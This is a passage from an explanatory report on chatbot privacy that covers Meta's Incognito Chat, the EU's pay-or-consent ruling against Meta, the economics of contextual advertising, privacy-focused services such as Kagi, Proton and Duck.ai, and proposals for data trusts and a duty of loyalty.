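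The design also affects lawsuits over harm, because much of the litigation against chatbot companies depends on what they knew. Christakis and Swire cite claims against OpenAI over deaths at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in 2026, and cases about teenagers who died by suicide. The more closely a company monitors conversations, the more evidence it creates that it knew about a danger, so a company that cannot read them creates much less.

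This could reward companies for not looking at users' requests. But claimants could still argue that a company should have known its product was dangerous. Because there would be no individual conversations to review, Christakis and Swire expect courts and regulators to look at how companies design their systems, including which requests the model refuses and when safety filters activate.

Meta's filters still work inside the protected environment. The model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb or direct a suicidal user to a helpline, and the system can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around its rules. But filters often miss harm in ambiguous requests, role play and plans that emerge over many messages, and nobody at Meta sees these failures unless the user reports them. Meta also cannot warn the police about threats it has not seen.

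Police are likely to object to these servers, as they have to encrypted messaging. Swire has long argued that police overstate what they lose to encryption, because investigators have more evidence than ever from location records, device data and cloud backups. This argument applies better to solving crimes than to preventing an attack that someone has discussed only with a chatbot.

A separate analysis, *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, argues that companies strengthen the case for legal protection of AI conversations when they voluntarily limit their own access. At present, two people who ask the same question can have very different protection from a court order, depending on which mode they used.

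### Memory without a readable profile

Incognito Chat does not remember earlier conversations, so someone who tells it about their antidepressant on Monday has to tell it again on Thursday. A user who wants Meta AI to remember has to use the ordinary version, and Meta uses those conversations to choose advertisements.

In *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, described Incognito Chat as "running a giant phone for AI" without having the passcode. He said WhatsApp may develop an option to keep some or all conversations within Private Processing for users who want a history. Christakis had earlier proposed a similar system, in which a chatbot could personalise its answers inside a sealed environment without passing anything to advertising or training. Neither Christakis nor Meta has published a design for such a memory.

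The simplest design would keep the memory on the phone, which already resends the conversation with each follow-up question and could attach earlier conversations too. Ten conversations a week of 2,000 words each add up to about a million words a year. That is only about 6 MB to store, but it would be slow and expensive for a model to read before each answer. The phone would need to select the relevant parts, or software in the protected environment would need to summarise the conversations and send the summary back to the phone.

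If Meta stored the memory on its servers, Meta would have to encrypt it with a key that only the user's devices had. After checking the attestation report, the phone would give that key to a protected environment for one session. Someone who lost their phone would lose the memory unless they had a backup key, which an attacker might steal. Every software update would produce a new fingerprint, and the phone would have to trust the new version with all the old conversations. At present a flaw might expose one chat, but with a memory it could expose several years of chats.

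A protected memory would still be a profile, and the assistant could still draw wrong conclusions from it or mention something private in an email. Anyone who unlocked the phone might also be able to read it. But Meta could not add it to its advertising profile of the user, a protection that no current chatbot memory setting can guarantee.

Companies can also withdraw private modes for commercial reasons. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages, saying that very few people had turned it on. Amazon gave a similar reason for withdrawing the Echo setting that kept recordings at home. Incognito Chat is also optional, and Meta earns less from people who use it because it cannot use what they say to choose advertisements.

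## Paying for privacy: subscriptions, contextual advertising and Meta's pay-or-consent offer

Meta can offer Incognito Chat for as long as it is willing to give up the revenue those conversations would bring in, and that willingness depends on how it makes money. A company that sells personalised advertising usually earns more the better it knows its users, while one that sells subscriptions or phones doesn't need to profile them, though it may still do so. Meta depends almost entirely on advertising, which brought in $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Since November 2023, Meta has also let people in the EU pay to use Facebook and Instagram without ads.

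### What the subscription costs and what it buys

Meta first charged €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in its phone apps, and cut the prices a year later. Meta's (2026) compliance report to the European Commission lists the current prices as €5.99 on a computer and €7.99 in the apps, where Meta passes on Apple's and Google's fees. Each additional linked account costs €4 more on a computer or €5 more in the apps. Someone who subscribes on a phone with one Facebook account and one linked Instagram account therefore pays €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year.

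Meta's subscription for a single account costs close to what the company earns from showing a person ads. Facebook took in about $23 per European user in the last quarter of 2023, or roughly €7 a month. That was its best quarter of the year, but poorer countries outside the EU lower the average.

Subscribers see no ads, and Meta stops combining their data across Facebook and Instagram for advertising. It still personalises the posts and videos they see. A subscriber who lingers on videos about dieting will presumably get more of them, so Meta still needs a profile of that person. Proton points out that paying also does not guarantee that Meta stops collecting data in the background, though Proton is a Swiss company that sells private email and a rival chatbot, so it has an interest in the comparison.

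### Article 5(2) and the €200 million fine

Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers, need a user's consent to combine personal data from one of their main services with data from another service, or to use data from other companies' sites for advertising. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must offer a less personalised but equivalent version and may not ask again for a year. Meta's advertising system counts as a separate service, so the rule also affects how Meta uses Facebook and Instagram data to choose ads.

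The Commission decided on 23 April 2025 that Meta's original offer broke this rule, and fined the company €200 million. Users could only accept full personalisation or pay. The offer gave them no equivalent service that used less of their data, and did not let them consent freely, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The decision covers only March to November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. Barczentewicz's critical analysis of the decision, *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, puts the maximum possible fine at €15.2 billion, or 10% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

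### Whether consent is free when refusal costs money

Meta's best argument comes from the EU Court of Justice, which wrote in its 2023 judgment on Meta that people who refuse tracking must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta adds that data protection authorities have accepted subscriptions in principle. Many European news sites offer the same choice, and a social network has to be funded somehow.

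The Digital Markets Act lets the less personalised version of a service be worse only where having less data directly makes it worse, for example by making ads less relevant. The Commission saw a subscription fee as a condition of access rather than a result of having less data, so if Meta offers the personalised version for free, it must offer the less personalised one for free too. The Commission therefore did not need to decide whether €9.99 was a fair price. In the decision, as quoted by Barczentewicz, it wrote that complying with the law is not "conditional upon preserving the profits gatekeepers generated prior to its adoption".

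The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of data protection authorities, reached a similar conclusion under the GDPR. In April 2024 it said that large platforms would in most cases fail to get valid consent if they only let users choose between tracking and a fee, and it urged them to consider a free version without behavioural advertising.

People's behaviour gives some support to the regulators. The European Commission reports that a significant percentage of users refused to let Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, combine their data, and refusing was free. The Austrian privacy group noyb has cited industry figures in which 99.9% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative is a fee of €1.99, although only 3% to 10% say they want personalised ads. The group campaigns on privacy and chose those figures, but a choice that nearly everyone makes against their stated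 wishes is poor evidence of what they want done with their data. Twenty services charging €5.99 a month each would cost €1,438 a year, so a price that looks reasonable for one company may make privacy unaffordable for most households if others copy it.

Barczentewicz's strongest objection is that the Commission never seriously examined what would happen to small businesses, which are outside the dispute but use Facebook and Instagram to find customers, if personalised ads became rarer or less effective. The costs to advertisers are real, even though the decision rests on users' right to choose, which does not depend on those costs.

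### The offer after the fine

Meta had already added a free version with "less personalised ads" in November 2024. These ads use a person's age, gender, location and device, the content they are looking at, and how they react to ads. Meta claims this takes 90% less data, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads*. Some of the ads interrupt browsing for a time.

In July 2025 the Commission wrote to Meta that the offer still needed more work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). Meta (2025) then warned investors that further changes could significantly reduce its European revenue. On 8 December the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's undertaking to give users an effective choice between sharing all their data and sharing less. Meta began showing the new screens in January 2026 and planned to make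 them impossible to dismiss from March.

The European consumer organisation BEUC tested the new screens. In November 2024, people who chose ads were told that they were "all set" before they reached the less personalised option, so most probably never saw it. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) finds that Meta has removed that message, but that the first screen still offers only a subscription or ads. The less personalised version appears two screens later, and Meta carries over people's earlier setting, which for most was full personalisation. BEUC also argues that the ad breaks are illegal, since having less data about someone does not force a company to interrupt them. This is a good argument under the Commission's own test. Meta could answer that it needs the breaks to make up for cheaper ads, but then people who refuse full personalisation would be losing time instead of paying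 money.

Noyb and two other groups go further in Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They want three options side by side on the first screen, with a free alternative that uses no personal data. Meta's version uses a record of which ads someone clicks, which is an implicit signal, and age and gender, which form a thin profile. But the Act asks for a "less personalised" alternative, so the groups need data protection law to require one that uses no personal data.

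The Commission has not ruled on the January version, as far as its public statements show. According to *Meta's refined 'pay or consent' model still falls short* (Crofts, 2026), it was still examining the changes in March 2026. In its annual report in May, it promised to gather evidence on their effects and on how many people choose each option. Meta has appealed against the 2025 decision to the EU's General Court. *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* (Gupta, 2025), a directory entry last checked in October 2026, lists the case as pending.

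### What ads earn without a profile

Contextual advertising doesn't need a profile of the user, because it matches ads to the current page or conversation. It is unclear whether a company can support itself this way, partly because estimates of the lost revenue range from about 4% to about 70%.

The low figure comes from *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019), which used a week of ad sales at a large American media company to compare ads shown to visitors with and without a cookie identifying their browser. After adjusting for other differences between the visitors, it found that the cookie raised revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad. In a Google experiment the same year, turning off other companies' cookies for a random share of visitors to 500 large sites cut average revenue from those visitors by 52%. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*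 (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) also found that revenue was 52% lower for Americans who had opted out of targeting than for those who had not. The UK's competition authority put the short-term loss for British publishers at around 70%.

Google's experiment has the best design, because it chose at random who kept their cookies. Marotta and colleagues had to rely on statistical adjustment, and their data came from one company. But Google's experiment only measures what happens to one group of visitors while advertisers can still buy profiled visitors elsewhere. Suppose advertisers spend €50 on each of two equally popular sites. If one site drops profiles, advertisers might move money to the other until the split is €30 and €70, and the first site loses 40%. If both drop profiles, advertisers have no reason to favour either site. If they then cut their total spending to €90, each site gets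 €45, a loss of 10%. A law that binds everyone could therefore cost publishers much less than these experiments suggest, though nobody has measured it.

A publisher's ad revenue also depends on how much of it goes to intermediaries. Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, stopped using tracking cookies in January 2020, and its online ad revenue in the first two months was more than 60% higher than a year earlier. Ster sold the ads itself and no longer shared the money with intermediaries. It also had a well-known name and a national audience, so a small blog could not expect the same increase.

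The more relevant figure for Meta is how much advertisers lose. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, including a Meta researcher, estimated that without data from other companies' sites and apps, the typical cost of winning one extra customer through Meta's ads would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. Advertisers in the study still benefited from the data Meta collects on its own services, so they would probably lose more if Meta dropped profiles altogether.

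Context is also worth more to advertisers in some products than in others. A search for "waterproof hiking boots" shows what the person wants to buy. Looking at a cousin's wedding photos on Facebook reveals very little about what someone wants to buy, which is why Meta relies so heavily on profiles. A chatbot conversation is more like the search, so OpenAI may lose less than Meta would by matching ads only to what the user is currently doing.

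### Companies that sell privacy

| Company or service | Main source of income | Data it needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Personalised advertising | A profile |
| DuckDuckGo search | Ads matched to the search | The current search |
| Kagi search | Subscriptions | Proof of payment |
| Proton's Lumo | Subscriptions | An account and proof of payment |
| Apple | Phones, computers and services | Little beyond the sale itself |

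Kagi, an American search engine without ads, charges $5 a month for 300 searches or $10 for unlimited ones. It promises not to log searches against accounts. Paying customers normally have to log in, which could let the company link their searches to them, so in 2025 Kagi added tokens that let a browser prove that someone has paid without showing who. The idea is similar to Apple's blind signatures. Kagi had about 50,000 paying members in mid-2025. At $10 a month each, they would bring in $6 million a year, enough for a small company but too little to build a complete index of the web, so Kagi also buys results from other search engines.

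Proton promises not to use conversations with its assistant, Lumo, to train AI, build profiles or choose ads. It encrypts chat history so that only the user can read it, which protects old conversations from thieves and from Proton. But the model still has to process each new question in readable form on servers that Proton controls, and Proton does not offer the sealed hardware that Apple and Meta use. The promise is also subject to Swiss law. In 2021 Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record the internet address of a French climate activist who used its email service. Proton complied, but it could not hand over the contents of the encrypted emails.

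DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address from a question and sends it, as its own request, to a model made by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its contracts bar the model companies from training on the questions and require them to delete what they receive within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. Chat history stays on the user's device. The basic service is free, and DuckDuckGo pays for it with contextual search ads and a subscription of about $10 a month that includes stronger models.

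A relay hides who is asking, but the model company still receives the full text, so someone who pastes in a CV has identified themselves. The user also has to trust DuckDuckGo, which handles both the IP address and the question. Its record is mostly good, apart from one lapse. In 2022 a security researcher found that its mobile browsers let some Microsoft trackers through because of a contract with Microsoft, whose ads it shows. DuckDuckGo then changed the contract and blocked most of the trackers.

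Apple earns about half its revenue from the iPhone and another quarter from services such as its app store. Because customers have already paid for the phone, Apple can afford to process their requests on the device, or on servers designed so that Apple cannot read them. Axios notes that this means Apple can keep and use less of a person's history to personalise its products. Apple also benefits from advertising. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari, so ads on Google provide part of the money that funds Apple's privacy protections. Apple also sells ads in its own app store. That business met the size thresholds of the Digital Markets Act in 2025, but the European Commission decided in February 2026 not to designate it.

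### A paid plan can still keep the chats

Paying for a chatbot can remove advertising as a reason to collect a user's data, but other reasons remain. OpenAI shows no ads on its Plus and Pro plans, but does show them on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Free users can avoid ads by accepting lower usage limits. This resembles the offer that got Meta into trouble, but Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act did not apply to OpenAI, which was not among the seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025.

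Chat companies also want to use conversations to improve their models. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. But under the consumer terms it introduced in autumn 2025, it may train on chats from free and paid personal accounts, including its most expensive plan, unless the user turns this off. It keeps the chats it uses for training for up to five years, and chats from users who opt out for 30 days.

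Customers who want an AI company to keep less of their data usually need a business contract. The preservation order in the New York Times case covered OpenAI's Plus and Pro subscribers, who had paid to avoid ads, but not its enterprise customers, who had paid for different storage rules.

### Moving the data to someone else

All these companies still decide what happens to the data they hold. Several proposals would change who decides.

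A personal data store gives each person their own space for their records, and apps ask for permission to read it. The best known is Solid, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Solid, a music app could read someone's listening history from their store, called a pod, and so could a rival app. The Flemish government has gone furthest, setting up a public company, Athumi, to provide pods through which people can, for example, share a diploma with an employer. The BBC and the English health service have run trials, but no large feed or chatbot uses Solid.

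The obvious reason is that a pod is useless without apps that support it, and the companies with the most users have the least to gain from supporting it. Also, once an app has read the listening history, nothing technical prevents it from keeping a copy and inferring a profile from it.

Members of a data cooperative pool their data and decide together who may use it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members release their health data to research projects case by case, and Driver's Seat, a US cooperative, helped ride-hailing drivers compare their earnings. Both had a purpose members could understand. A general cooperative for advertising profiles would struggle to cover its costs. If Meta earns at most €7 a month from a European user and the cooperative received a tenth of that, each member would get under €9 a year.

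In a data trust, trustees decide how people's data are used and have a legal duty to act for those people, so members don't have to vote on every request. The best-known attempt was the trust that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed for sensor data in a new district of Toronto. Critics doubted that a trust designed by the company would be independent of it, and Sidewalk abandoned the whole project in May 2020. Britain's Open Data Institute has tested data trusts with less personal data, on subjects such as food waste and the illegal wildlife trade.

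The EU tried to help organisations such as data cooperatives with its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023 and requires intermediaries that serve individuals to act in those people's best interests. Few have registered. The law gives them duties and a label but does not provide them with data. A cooperative still depends on each member to request their records from Google or Meta, and the portability rules do not cover what those companies have inferred.

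### A duty of loyalty

The other approach leaves the data where it is and limits what the holder may do with it. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who also learn secrets through their work. Richards and Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, developed this into a proposed rule that a company may not use people's data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

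Such a duty would avoid the argument over whether consent is freely given, because consent would not excuse a disloyal use. If someone told a chatbot about gambling debts, the company could not use this to show them betting ads, even if they had consented. An ad for debt advice would be a harder case, and a judge or regulator would have to decide whether it was in the user's interest.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raised the main objection to giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users. Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and if the company depends on personalised advertising, the two duties conflict. Such a company earns more by keeping people watching its feed, whereas a doctor does not earn more by keeping patients in the waiting room. Khan and Pozen also feared that courts would interpret the duty weakly,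 and that companies would use it to fend off stricter rules about their size and business model. Richards and Hartzog reply that the conflict is the reason for having the duty, since the law can put users' interests ahead of shareholders'.

A duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data has hardly been tested. The Data Care Act, a US Senate bill first introduced in 2018, would create one but has not become law. A broader privacy bill with a section on loyalty passed a House committee in 2022 but never reached a full House vote. The closest rule in force in the EU requires data intermediaries to act in people's best interests, but it does not bind Meta, Google or OpenAI when they use profiles they have built themselves.
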